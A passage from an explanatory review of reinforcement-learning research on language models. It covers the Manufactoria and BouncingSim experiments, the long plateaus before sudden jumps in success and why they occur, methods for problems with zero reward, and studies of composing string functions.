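Sun and colleagues base their claim of novelty on the notation, the puzzle families, and the strategies needed. They designed the puzzle families themselves instead of copying the game's levels, and they argue that a language with only two kinds of node, each of which does very little, requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

The notation is certainly new, though copies of the old game may exist online. The model does not have to work out the notation itself, because Sun and colleagues explain every node type and syntax rule in the prompt and include a worked example, a factory that accepts a robot carrying a single red tape.

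The puzzle families are worded in new ways, but some of the underlying problems are old. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to what it reads. A factory built only from pullers is a finite automaton whose states are the factory's nodes. The HAS family requires only building an automaton that detects a given pattern in a string, which is a standard exercise in computing courses.

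The claim about strategies therefore fails for HAS, which needs no painters, but is more convincing for PREPEND. Painters add symbols only at the back of the tape, so a factory that must put BR in front of RB has to move the original symbols to the back. One way is to paint a yellow symbol as a marker, then a blue and a red, which gives RBYBR. The factory then removes symbols from the front and repaints each one at the back until it reaches the marker, giving BYBRR and then YBRRB. Removing the marker leaves BRRB. This method works if the original tape contains no yellow. Someone who knows finite automata would still have to invent it or know the theory of machines that use a queue as memory.

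Sun and colleagues print one of the starting model's failed answers to a HAS puzzle, in which the factory had to accept any tape containing BRRR. The model had the right idea: it proposed a finite state machine and drew up a table of states for how much of the pattern had matched so far. However, its program rejected the robot at the first color that did not fit, so it accepted only tapes that begin with BRRR, as a START puzzle would require. The model also listed BBRRR among the tapes its factory would accept, although the program rejects that tape at the second blue. Finally, the program included a special rejection node, which the notation does not have.

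After training, the model solved the same puzzle with the same sequence of states but with four important changes to the routes. A red at the first node now leads back to that node, and a blue at any later node leads to the node for "one blue seen", because that blue may start a new match. The new program also has yellow-green pullers. When a tape runs out, the two kinds of puller pass the robot back and forth forever, which counts as rejection, as the model wrote in its reasoning.

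The one printed answer suggests that the starting model knew the method but failed to carry it out correctly, though a single example cannot show how often the model came this close. A simple control would be to ask the starting model for the same automaton as a table of states or a Python function, but Sun and colleagues report no such test. If the model succeeded, the gap would lie in the notation.

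### From no successes to nearly all

In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, on 742 puzzles from the HAS family. They used GRPO without the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and tried three reward schedules.

With a binary reward, the success rate never rose substantially. With a dense reward based on the share of tests passed, the model's score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, and fewer than 0.01% of its programs were fully correct. A third schedule used the dense reward as a warm-up, then switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

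The model made 345,600 attempts during the 450-step plateau, at 768 rollouts per step. The evaluation that gave a score of zero used 12,800, or 128 for each of the 100 test puzzles. A success rate of 0.01% would look like zero on most charts but would still produce about 35 correct programs over the plateau, and a rate of 1% would produce 3,456. A rate of about one in 115,000 is enough for a 95% chance of at least one success during the plateau.

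The successes were also thinly spread. Each training puzzle came up about 29 times during the plateau, so the model made roughly 465 attempts at it. At a success rate of 0.01%, fewer than one puzzle in twenty would have had any correct answer. The model could therefore master the family only if a success on one puzzle helped with the others. This is plausible in HAS, because the same method finds both BRRR and GGRBB, and every puzzle comes with the same explanation of the notation. In a training set of unrelated hard problems, a lucky answer to one would help much less with the others.

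The original 12,800 failures allow an average success rate of at most 0.023%. Even at that rate, plain GRPO would have met a correct program every five or six steps. Since it stagnated, the true rate was probably much lower. Either way, training made the model at least four thousand times more likely to write a correct program. Smaller differences can shrink with more sampling. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the starting model solved 87 of the 121 cases where only the trained model had found the answer, once it had 56 more samples. A few dozen extra samples would not close the gap on HAS.

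HAS therefore meets the usual pass@k standard for discovery, but the printed answers suggest that training made a known method work in a new notation. That is a real gain, because a programmer has to write working automata as well as describe them, but it falls short of the "new strategies" that Sun and colleagues claim. The abrupt rise in success rate doesn't settle whether the model discovered a new strategy, because a rate that grows in proportion to itself looks flat for a long time and then very steep.

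A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, so the plateau lasted about 32 hours. A group that stopped after a day without visible progress would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

Sun and colleagues found the same plateau and jump when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on HAS and the Qwen model on REGEX. The starting model had a small but nonzero success rate on REGEX, and 100 steps of warm-up made learning faster and steadier than using a binary reward from the start. Performance on REGEX collapsed when training continued past its peak. The published settings list a single random seed, so the length of the plateau could vary considerably between runs.

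### What partial credit can and cannot do

The dense reward failed as the only reward but succeeded as a warm-up, and the programs it favours explain why. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test whose correct outcome is rejection. A factory that accepts only tapes beginning with the pattern passes more tests, failing only those in which the pattern comes later.

Suppose a group of sixteen answers contains seven factories that score 0.5 by rejecting everything, eight near misses that score 0.8, and one correct factory that scores 1. GRPO gives the correct factory an advantage of about +1.9 and each near miss about +0.7. The eight near misses together have three times the weight of the correct factory, so the update mostly teaches the model to write more near misses. A binary reward would penalise the near misses along with the factories that reject everything. In a group with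 no correct factory, though, only the dense reward has any effect, and it moves the model from rejecting everything towards near misses. In HAS a near miss is only a few routes away from a solution, so a model that writes many near misses will occasionally write a correct program.

This account may also explain why the recipe failed on PREPEND, where the dense reward rose modestly and levelled off while the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero. A factory that just paints BR at the back earns some credit, because it gives the right result for an empty tape and for a tape that is itself BR. But no small change turns it into a factory that cycles the whole tape past a marker. Sun and colleagues conclude that warm-up depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the family. They report success on HAS, which needs a textbook method, and failure on PREPEND, which is much closer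 to what they mean by a new strategy.

No independent group seems to have repeated the Manufactoria experiment, but work on other tasks supports the general rule that partial credit can get training started where a binary reward cannot. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a binary reward was enough to train a video-generating model on mazes, which it could already solve fairly often. The binary reward gave little useful signal on the puzzle games FlowFree and Sokoban, where initial success was near zero. A reward that gave separate credit for parts of a solution fixed this.

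*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests the rule in a simpler setting, where a model must produce one string that it almost never writes. A dense reward, based on the number of edits separating the output from the target, taught it the string, and a binary reward did not. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning merely selects among a model's existing answers. In a failure much like PREPEND, a heavily penalised version of the model never wrote the exact string under either reward, although its average dense reward climbed to about 0.6.

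*ExpRL* (2026) uses a similar two-stage schedule in mathematics. In the first stage, a language model that has the reference solution grades partial progress. The second stage trains on a binary reward. Pass@k on unseen competition problems rose during the first stage, most clearly at low and moderate k, but the warm-up in Manufactoria produced almost no complete solutions by itself.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) reports that, on ordinary programming problems, partial credit for the share of tests passed did not improve on a binary reward. Among groups whose answers did not all score the same, 77.5% had at least three different scores, so the two rewards were not nearly identical, as they would be if programs tended to pass all the tests or none. The paper attributes the result to the direction in which partial credit pushes the model,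 which fits the near-miss arithmetic above. Partial credit seems to help when complete solutions are too rare to learn from, and to lose its advantage once they are common.

A designer can also restrict partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a software change that meets 3 of 12 requirements scores 0.25, but one that breaks something that used to work scores zero, however many requirements it meets. A comparable rule for HAS might give no reward to a factory that rejects every robot. Sun and colleagues simply used the fraction of tests passed as the reward.

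### Attempts to shorten the plateau

Sun and colleagues tried two ways to make better use of rare successes. One of them, experience replay, saves each correct answer and adds up to three of the most recent ones to the new rollouts when the same puzzle comes up again. Once the model has solved a puzzle, that puzzle's group therefore always includes a correct answer. With replay, the jump came earlier but the model took longer to reach its final level. Sun and colleagues attribute the slower finish to the saved answers, which came from earlier versions of the model and so differ from what the current one would write.

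They then added feedback from the checker. When an answer failed, the trainer removed its end-of-text marker, inserted the failed test cases and let the model continue. One round of this feedback also made the jump happen earlier, but it made training less stable. The model often kept its original solution even after seeing the failed tests.

A third approach replaced partial credit with easier puzzles. The model first trained on 350 puzzles from START, APPEND and EXACT. It then moved to one of two Easy families, REGEX (560 puzzles) or COMPR (535 puzzles), before training on HAS. It mastered HAS almost completely after REGEX, but its success rate stayed low after COMPR.

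This comparison is the best evidence that the model learned more than the notation's grammar. Both branches began with the same Basic puzzles and then trained on hundreds more in the same notation, so both should have succeeded if grammar had been the only obstacle. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to task structure, since REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, while COMPR involves treating the tape as a number. A more specific explanation is that REGEX puzzles contain repeated patterns, which require routes back to earlier nodes. The starting model's failed BRRR program lacked these routes. START and EXACT puzzles do not teach them, because the correct method for both is to reject a robot at the first mismatch.

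The comparison covers only two intermediate families. They are judged equally hard based on the average scores of four other models, which may not match their difficulty for a small model partway through training. The comparison still shows that a curriculum ordered by difficulty alone can fail. To pick REGEX in advance, an experimenter would need to know which skill the model was missing.

### Bouncing balls and the limits of transfer

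HAS test puzzles come from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the perfect score shows that the model learned a general procedure for that family, but not how far the procedure extends. Sun and colleagues studied transfer with bouncing-ball problems called BouncingSim. Each prompt describes a scene, such as a triangular ball moving inside a rotating triangular box. The model writes a Python function to predict positions, which must match those from the Box2D physics engine within a set tolerance at every time tested.

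BouncingSim is much less novel than Manufactoria. Writing a program that shows a ball bouncing in a spinning shape was already a popular informal test of language models, and the starting model solved some of the easiest problems. Sun and colleagues therefore used a binary reward from the start. They trained the same Qwen model for 300 steps on 6,000 Basic problems, 1,000 from each of six families: rotating balls, rotating boxes, moving boxes, gravity, several boxes and several balls. The training success rate stayed near zero until about step 200, after more than 150,000 attempts, and then jumped to around 70%.

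The trained model solved new Basic problems 70–85% of the time. Its scores fell as the boxes became smaller and gained more sides and the balls moved faster.

| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Two trained skills combined, Basic | 60–70% |
| Periodic paths | Near zero |

The small model's scores on Basic problems are high even compared with those of much larger models. GPT-5 solved only about 30% of the Basic problems with several boxes. Training on thousands of problems in one format evidently gave the small model an advantage on that format, but the advantage did not extend to Hard problems. This decline would be expected if the programs handled simple collisions correctly but made errors that multiplied when collisions came faster, so it does not by itself show that the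 model lacked a concept it needed.

More surprisingly, the model learned to combine skills it had practised separately. Before training, it solved almost no problems that combined two families, such as a moving box with gravity. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of them, nearly the same rate as on single-skill problems. Combining skills had worked poorly in the same group's earlier tests on mathematics. The group suggests that skills are easier to combine in programs, because one program can contain both a function that updates the box and a function that applies gravity, while a mathematical problem with two parts may need an idea that neither part requires.

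The scores near zero came on the periodic paths. In Sun and colleagues' construction, a ball shuttles between two regular polygons, one inside the other, that rotate together. Its path repeats exactly if the polygons turn by a whole number of sides during each flight. For polygons with n sides that rotate at a rate ω, the condition is

ω × flight time = k × 2π/n, for some whole number k.

The model probably fails here because its programs were not accurate simulators to begin with, as its low scores on Hard problems also suggest. Sun and colleagues argue instead that it would have to discover a new invariant, a quantity or pattern that stays fixed through the motion. But a correct simulator would produce the periodic path by computing each bounce in turn, without recognising the pattern.

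The periodic problems may also be harder simply because their boxes turn faster. In the published example of a Basic problem, the ball moves at about 220 metres per second and the box turns at 0.17 radians per second. A ball at that speed takes about 0.64 seconds to travel between two squares whose sides are 140 metres apart. The squares must make a quarter turn in that time, which requires about 2.5 radians per second. Boxes in the Hard tier turn at only 1.0 to 1.5 radians per second. Polygons with more sides can turn more slowly, so speed may not explain every failure. A fairer test would compare periodic paths with ordinary paths in boxes that turn equally fast.

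## Why success can stay near zero and then jump

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise in success on Manufactoria a "grokking moment". The term "grokking" comes from research on supervised learning, where it refers to a different kind of delay. The plateau in reinforcement learning may have a simpler cause, which a short calculation can illustrate.

### Grokking in supervised learning

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers of about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. One operation was division modulo 97, in which 5 divided by 3 is 34 because 3 × 34 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so it had to work out the structure from the equations alone. It trained on half of the possible equations and was tested on the other half.

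The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen equations it barely beat chance until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to reach the same accuracy. In between, its loss on the unseen equations rose for a long time before it fell.

The delay depended heavily on the set-up. On another table, when the network trained on 25–30% of the equations, removing one more percentage point of data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose together. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes. One common explanation of grokking is that weight decay slowly replaces a memorized solution with a simpler, general one. This can't fully explain grokking, because the million-step run used no weight decay.

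In the Manufactoria run, fewer than 1% of the model's training attempts succeeded throughout the plateau, so it had hardly any correct answers to memorize and later replace with a general method. In a reinforcement-learning equivalent of the result in Power and colleagues, a model would earn nearly full reward on its training puzzles, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly solve those too. Calling both cases "grokking" can therefore mislead, because explanations of how a network moves from memorizing to generalizing do not apply to a model that has yet to solve its training problems.

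### Deriving the wait

A delayed jump can happen without any discovery. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which sets its probability of solving a single task, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and is trained with GRPO at a small learning rate η. Real models have billions of parameters and train on many prompts, but this toy model, like them, learns only from its own successes. If p is far below 1/G, where G is the number of answers in a group, a group almost never contains two right answers.

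1. A group contains a right answer with probability of about G × p. Otherwise every reward is 0 and θ does not move.
2. When a right answer turns up, Bay and Yearick's result gives the size of the update, which is the group's standard deviation times the contrast between right and wrong answers. The standard deviation is √(G−1)/G and the contrast in this model is exactly 1, so θ rises by η√(G−1)/G.
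3. Multiplying the two gives the average rise in θ per step, which is η√(G−1) × p.
4. A small change in θ changes p by p(1−p) times as much, or about p times as much when p is small.

The success probability therefore grows at the rate

dp/dt ≈ η√(G−1) × p²

One factor of p is there because successes are rare, and the other because a small probability moves in proportion to its own size. Dividing both sides by p² shows that 1/p falls in a straight line, by η√(G−1) per step. The time needed to go from p₀ to p₁ is

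(1/p₀ − 1/p₁) ÷ (η√(G−1))

and the wait for the jump is roughly proportional to 1/p₀. Going from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes 9,000 units of time and going from 0.001 to 0.01 takes 900. A model that starts at 0.0001 spends about 99% of the wait below a success rate of 1%, where most charts show a flat line.

The same arithmetic plausibly describes the 450 steps on Manufactoria. If the success rate was 0.01% when the plateau began, it would have been only 0.02% halfway through and 0.1% after 405 steps, and it would have passed 1% about five steps before the end. By the same formula, going from 16 to 64 answers per prompt would roughly halve the number of steps, but each step would need four times as many samples.

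### How earlier theory supports and corrects the formula

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same squared dependence on the success rate for REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that multiplies each update by the raw reward. In their smallest example, an agent sees one of two situations and has to pick the matching one of two actions. If learning in one situation doesn't affect the other, the agent's success rate J in each situation improves at a rate proportional to J²(1−J)², which is close to J² when J is small. They found no plateau in the same example under supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right action every time. The reinforcement-learning update contains an extra factor of J because the agent has to find the right action before it can learn from it.

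That factor greatly affects the wait. In the one-number model, supervised learning gives dp/dt ≈ ηp, so every tenfold increase in p takes equally long. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes about 4.6/η steps with supervised learning and about 2,560/η under GRPO with groups of 16, which is roughly 550 times as long.

The p² growth rate needs correcting when groups contain several successes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO using the true mean and standard deviation of the rewards instead of estimates from a small group. A right answer then gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and in the one-number model p grows at a rate proportional to p^1.5 instead of p². Starting with p ten times lower makes the wait only about three times as long. With groups of 16, the p^1.5 rate becomes accurate once p is well above 1/16. When p is 0.01%, fewer than one group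 in 600 contains a success, and p² is the better approximation.

Mroueh also derives a formula for the success probability after each round of training, assuming each round finds the best possible model for GRPO's objective with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 1 and his stabilizing constant of 0.00001, the formula predicts that success rises from 0.01% to practically 100% in a single round. The plateau therefore comes from small steps and limited samples, because the objective already overwhelmingly favours the right answer. Like the one-number model, the formula requires a starting probability above zero.

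### What the shape of the curve leaves open

A sudden jump can come from amplifying rare successes the model already had, so the shape of the curve alone is not evidence of discovery. Gradual improvement on each step of a long solution can produce the same shape, because the chance of getting twenty steps right in a row stays near zero until the model gets each one right most of the time. Compressed steps (described in the section on symbol rewriting) also become common only late in training.

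The visible jump also comes long after any discovery of a method during training. The discovery happens when the method first appears in a rollout, which may be hundreds of steps before the success rate reaches 1%. To learn what happened, an experimenter needs three kinds of record from before the rate reaches 1%.

Estimating the success rate p requires far more samples than usual. At 0.01%, the standard evaluation of 12,800 attempts would find one or two successes, while 100,000 attempts would find about ten, enough for a rough estimate. The experimenter can then plot 1/p against the number of steps, using estimates from several checkpoints. Pure amplification would produce a straight line under the simplest account, or a gentler curve if growth follows p^1.5. Steady amplification would be a poor explanation if the success rate stayed level for hundreds of steps and then rose a hundredfold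 within ten steps.

The first successful rollouts show which method the model used. On a HAS puzzle, for example, a correct factory needs routes back to earlier nodes. If the first successes already had those routes and the later ones looked the same, training made an existing solution more common. Programs from the starting model, including those that fail for other reasons, could help show when the method first appeared if they are checked for such routes.

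Comparing a model's answers at checkpoints saved around the transition can show whether its method changed. The model might pass a few tests by luck with a clumsy program early on, then switch to a general procedure. The switch would be visible in its answers, but the reward curve could look the same without one. The warm-up on Manufactoria is a further complication, because it may have raised the success rate from almost zero to a workable level before the plateau began.

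### Optimizers and mixed problem sets

The one-number model uses plain gradient steps, but laboratories usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's update by the root-mean-square size of its recent gradients. When only a fraction of steps contains a success, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to that fraction, but the root-mean-square shrinks only with the square root of the fraction. Adam therefore partly offsets the slowdown caused by rare successes, and in the idealized model growth follows p^1.5 instead of p². This holds if successes are frequent enough to remain in Adam's running average, which typically covers about a thousand steps. In a mixed set, gradients from other problems also enter that average and may cancel much of the benefit.

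Experiments on supervised grokking give direct evidence that the optimizer affects the delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) introduces a modified natural gradient descent, a method that rescales updates according to the geometry of the model. The modified method removed the plateau on modular addition and sparse parity, two standard tests for grokking. Plateau length is therefore a poor measure of task difficulty unless the optimizer and learning rate stay the same.

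Training on a mix of problems can shorten or lengthen the period of near-zero success. Schaul and colleagues measure the relation between two tasks by the angle between their gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning one task helps with the other. In their example, the gradients partly oppose each other because the two situations share one parameter, a general preference for one action over the other. As the agent masters the first situation, its success on the second can fall towards zero, and recovery is very slow because progress there depends on the square of the success rate. Runs with eight situations went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. Giving each situation its own parameters largely removed the problem.

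Both effects are possible because a language model shares nearly all its parameters across tasks. The Manufactoria curriculum is consistent with this, since practice on REGEX led to mastery of HAS and practice on COMPR did not. Prakash and Buvanesh, who studied training with zero reward, recommend using whatever easier instances are available, but caution that they tested only one type of task, graph search. In a mixed set, if fifty puzzle families each jump at a different time, their average success rate climbs smoothly, so a smooth average is no evidence that any single family improved gradually.

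### Methods for problems on which every rollout fails

The waiting-time formula suggests that breaking a hard problem into parts could shorten the wait. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a million attempts because it has to get two independent halves right, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The wait is proportional to a million if the model trains on the whole problem, but only to a thousand for each half if it trains on the halves separately.

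*TD-Grokking* (Xi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this idea. When all the model's attempts at a problem fail, the method splits the problem into subproblems that each make sense on their own and have an answer a program can check. If a subproblem is still too hard, the method splits that too, which produces a tree. The model can solve some of the problems at the ends of the branches, so it gets rewards there even though it got none on the original problem.

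They report that TD-Grokking beat plain GRPO and every other baseline on mathematical and medical questions. It scored 90.2% on MATH-500, 83.3% on AMC 2023, 48.3% on AIME 2024 and 40.4% on AIME 2025. On medical questions it scored 58.3% on PubMedQA and 31.3% on MedQA. These are averages over standard benchmarks, so they don't measure how often the trained model solved the root problems, which a claim of discovery would depend on. The method also requires the model to combine what it learns from the separate parts of a problem. Sun and colleagues found that skills practised separately combined well in programs but poorly in their earlier mathematics experiments.

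*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses sub-questions as hints for the original problem instead of as problems with their own rewards. A copy of the model first learns to write the sub-questions, earning a reward if a solver that sees them gets at least one correct answer in several attempts. When the main model's average reward on a problem is low, it tries again with the hints, then learns to reproduce its correct answers without them. The hints raised pass@k before any such training, and Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model had the knowledge but could not combine it. But if no set of hints ever leads to a correct answer, the copy that writes them also gets zero reward and has nothing to learn from.

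*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) scores the reasoning in failed answers. The paper first reports the share of prompts that gave no right answer before training and after one pass through the data with GRPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% on the MATH training problems and from 82.9% to 78.2% on a harder set. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it fell by about two percentage points on each.

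VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are wrong, it uses a process reward model, a separate network trained to score each step of a solution. Each step gets the sum of its own score and those of all later steps. VeriGate then standardizes these sums within the group, as GRPO does with rewards.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all of these sums, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the training signal unchanged. This does not protect against padding. If ten mediocre steps score 0.5 each, the first step's total is 5, but if three good steps score 0.9 each, the first step's total is only 2.7. Agrawal and colleagues also found that wrong answers with high process scores tended to be longer, though this was in a baseline trained directly on those scores.

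The headline gains over GRPO, about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, are averages of relative improvements. The average score over the six benchmarks rose by about 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50% on AIME 2024, amounts to solving one more problem out of thirty.

A second experiment is more relevant to zero-reward problems. Agrawal and colleagues collected the 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller model still failed on every attempt after one pass of GRPO, and trained a model on only those problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

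| Training problems | GRPO, MATH-500 | VeriGate, MATH-500 | GRPO, AMC | VeriGate, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full MATH training set | 39.8 | 41.6 | 15.1 | 27.7 |
| Only the problems where every attempt failed | 20.0 | 35.0 | 7.2 | 22.9 |

VeriGate helped far more when the easy problems were missing. But on MATH-500, plain GRPO with the easy problems still beat VeriGate without them, which supports the advice to mix in easier instances before trying a more elaborate reward. Despite the benchmark gains, the rate of correct answers on the hard problems the model had failed to solve stayed close to zero under every method.

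These problems may also be easier than "zero reward" suggests. With the eight answers per prompt used here, a model that solves a problem 8% of the time will get all eight wrong about half the time, and eight failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%. For some of the 2,969 problems, the model probably needed only more samples to find a correct answer. HAS, where 12,800 attempts failed, is a much stricter test of whether a method can learn without any initial successes.

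## Invented string functions: combining known skills

Splitting a hard problem into parts helps only if the model can recombine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied that step separately in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a language model 25 small text operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems that nest one operation inside another. The trained model could handle deeper nesting than it had practised. Similar experiments by other groups have had mixed results, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in training setup.

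### Teaching the functions, then hiding them

The operations are short Python functions. One reverses a string, another removes its vowels, and another doubles every character. Yuan and colleagues replaced the functions' names with meaningless labels such as func_16, so only the names are new. Three pairs of functions (for repeating, rotating and interleaving strings) produce the same results with different code, so there are slightly fewer distinct operations than functions.

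The first stage of training used rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. Yuan and colleagues generated 50,000 problems, each applying one function to a string of 3 to 10 characters. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the function's code and sampled ten answers to each problem. They discarded the problems that the model always solved, kept the correct answers to the rest, and deleted the code from the prompts. Training on the resulting 116,000 examples forced the model to remember what each function's label stood for.

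In the second stage, prompts identified functions only by their labels, as in func_2(func_16(x), 3). The model trained by reinforcement learning with a binary reward and 16 answers per prompt. One version trained on single functions, one on two-function problems, and one on an equal mix. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two sets, trained on combinations from one set, and tested on combinations from the other. The model had learned each test function individually but had never trained on combining them.

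### A nested call, worked by hand

One test problem asks for the value of func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). As in ordinary Python, the innermost function comes first.

| Function | Effect | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| func_2 | Removes vowels | htoek | htk |
| func_14 | Doubles every character | htk | hhttkk |
| func_10 | Alternates lower and upper case | hhttkk | hHtTkK |

Swapping the last two steps would give hhTTkk, so the model has to get the order right as well as the functions.

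After the first stage alone, the model applied one function and stopped at hToEk. It also gave func_14 the effect of func_10. The model trained with reinforcement learning on single functions applied func_2 and func_10 but left out func_14, and answered hTk. The model trained on two-function problems reached hHtTkK, but inefficiently. It first doubled the letters of the original string, including the vowels, then started again from the vowel-free string and repeated the calculation several times.

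### What practice on two functions taught

Reinforcement learning on single-function problems raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% with two functions and near zero with three or more. After training on two-function problems, the model solved 64% of new ones. Its accuracy also rose from about 5% to nearly 30% with three functions and from about 1% to 15% with four, although it had not trained on either. Each additional function cut the success rate by about half, as one would expect of a model that has a general procedure but makes mistakes carrying it out. Later steps are also harder because the strings tend to get longer as functions double or mirror them.

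Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems did much worse. In each of six rounds, the current model answered the problems and trained on its own correct answers. Its accuracy reached only 15% on new two-function problems and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems.

One possible reason is that some functions often leave a string unchanged. Reversing word order does nothing to a single word, and removing adjacent repeats does nothing to most random strings. A model that ignores one of the two functions will therefore sometimes be right. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on those answers along with the sound ones and never penalizes the shortcut when it fails. GRPO, however, makes a failed shortcut less likely whenever another answer in the group is correct. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their two methods also used different learning rates and batch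 sizes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of penalizing wrong answers.

To see how the models failed, Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort answers to three-function problems into categories. Before the second stage, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in more than 35%. The proportions were similar after rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems and after reinforcement learning on single functions. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, the model never ignored the nesting, and 28.1% of its answers were correct. The most common failure, at 55%, was a mistake within a single function. The category rules exaggerate the growth of these mistakes, because they counted a mistake within a function only if the model had understood the nesting. But the model stopped ignoring the nesting, which is evidence of a change in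 behaviour that an accuracy score alone would not show.

### Transfer to a number puzzle

Yuan and colleagues also tested the string-trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. None of the models received reinforcement learning on Countdown, though some had learned its basic skills through rejection fine-tuning in the first stage.

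| Training before the test | Accuracy with three numbers |
|---|---|
| Basic Countdown and string skills only | About 17% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on single string functions | About 20% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on one- and two-function string problems | 35% |

On puzzles with four numbers, the last model solved about 6% and the others almost none. A model that had practised nesting string functions but had never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely, so the practice helped only when the model already had those skills.

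Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to compose skills. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model learned to deal with every part of a problem before answering. Before the second stage, it usually stopped after one function, and a model with that habit would do badly at any task with several steps. Reinforcement learning on single functions could not have changed the habit, because a single-function problem is finished after one step. This would still be a useful thing to learn, but it is a more modest ability than composition. (The later section on Countdown looks at the kinds of solution that models find there.)

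### The "reranking illusion"

Yuan and colleagues use their results to challenge the sceptical reading of pass@k. They compared models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With one or two functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks, but with three or more functions the lead grew. With five, it rose from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024.

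They argue that an average over easy and hard problems can hide the second pattern, an effect they call the "reranking illusion". Suppose 80% of a benchmark is easy and 20% is hard. Suppose also that, as the number of attempts rises from one to 1,024, the trained model's lead falls from 20 points to zero on the easy problems and grows from 4 points to 25 on the hard ones. The average lead then falls from about 17 points to 5, and a reader who sees only the average would conclude that training had merely made the model more reliable.

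This can explain a shrinking lead, but not why the starting models in Yue and colleagues' experiments overtook the trained ones at large k. That could only happen if training made some problems harder for the model to solve.

A growing lead does not establish discovery either, because the conclusion still depends on how many attempts the models get. If the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model once in 1,000, the lead grows to about 54 points at 1,024 attempts, but at 100,000 both almost always succeed. Yuan and colleagues accept this and chose about 1,000 attempts as a practical limit.

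The pass@k curves show that the starting model's 5% average on three-function problems must have come mostly from a minority of them, perhaps ones in which a function leaves the string unchanged. If it had solved every such problem 5% of the time, it would have solved nearly all of them within 100 attempts and the trained model's lead would have vanished. Instead, the lead grew. On most of the other problems, the starting model's success rate was far below 5%, and these are the best candidates for discovery in this experiment.

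### Practising skills apart

The strongest contrary result comes from *OMEGA*, an earlier benchmark by the group that later built the Manufactoria puzzles. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on pairs of mathematical skills, practised separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. Training often raised accuracy on the separate skills above 69%, but it usually raised accuracy on the combined problems by a few points or not at all.

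One pair of skills was finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problem is to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Reinforcement learning on the two skills did not improve performance on problems of this type.

However, the model did not learn every skill well enough for a fair test. Its accuracy on pattern matching rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model that usually fails at one skill can't be expected to solve problems that combine it with another. The best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems. Replacing either skill in those pairs with a neighbouring one reduced the gain, and replacing both often removed or reversed it. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that skills combine only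 when they are closely related. In their later work on bouncing-ball programs, models combined separately practised skills much more readily.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) directly compares practice on single skills with practice on combinations of them. Its tasks use data structures such as lists, trees and heaps. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert one number into a list. A combined problem chains several operations. For example, the model starts with [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0, then inserts 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

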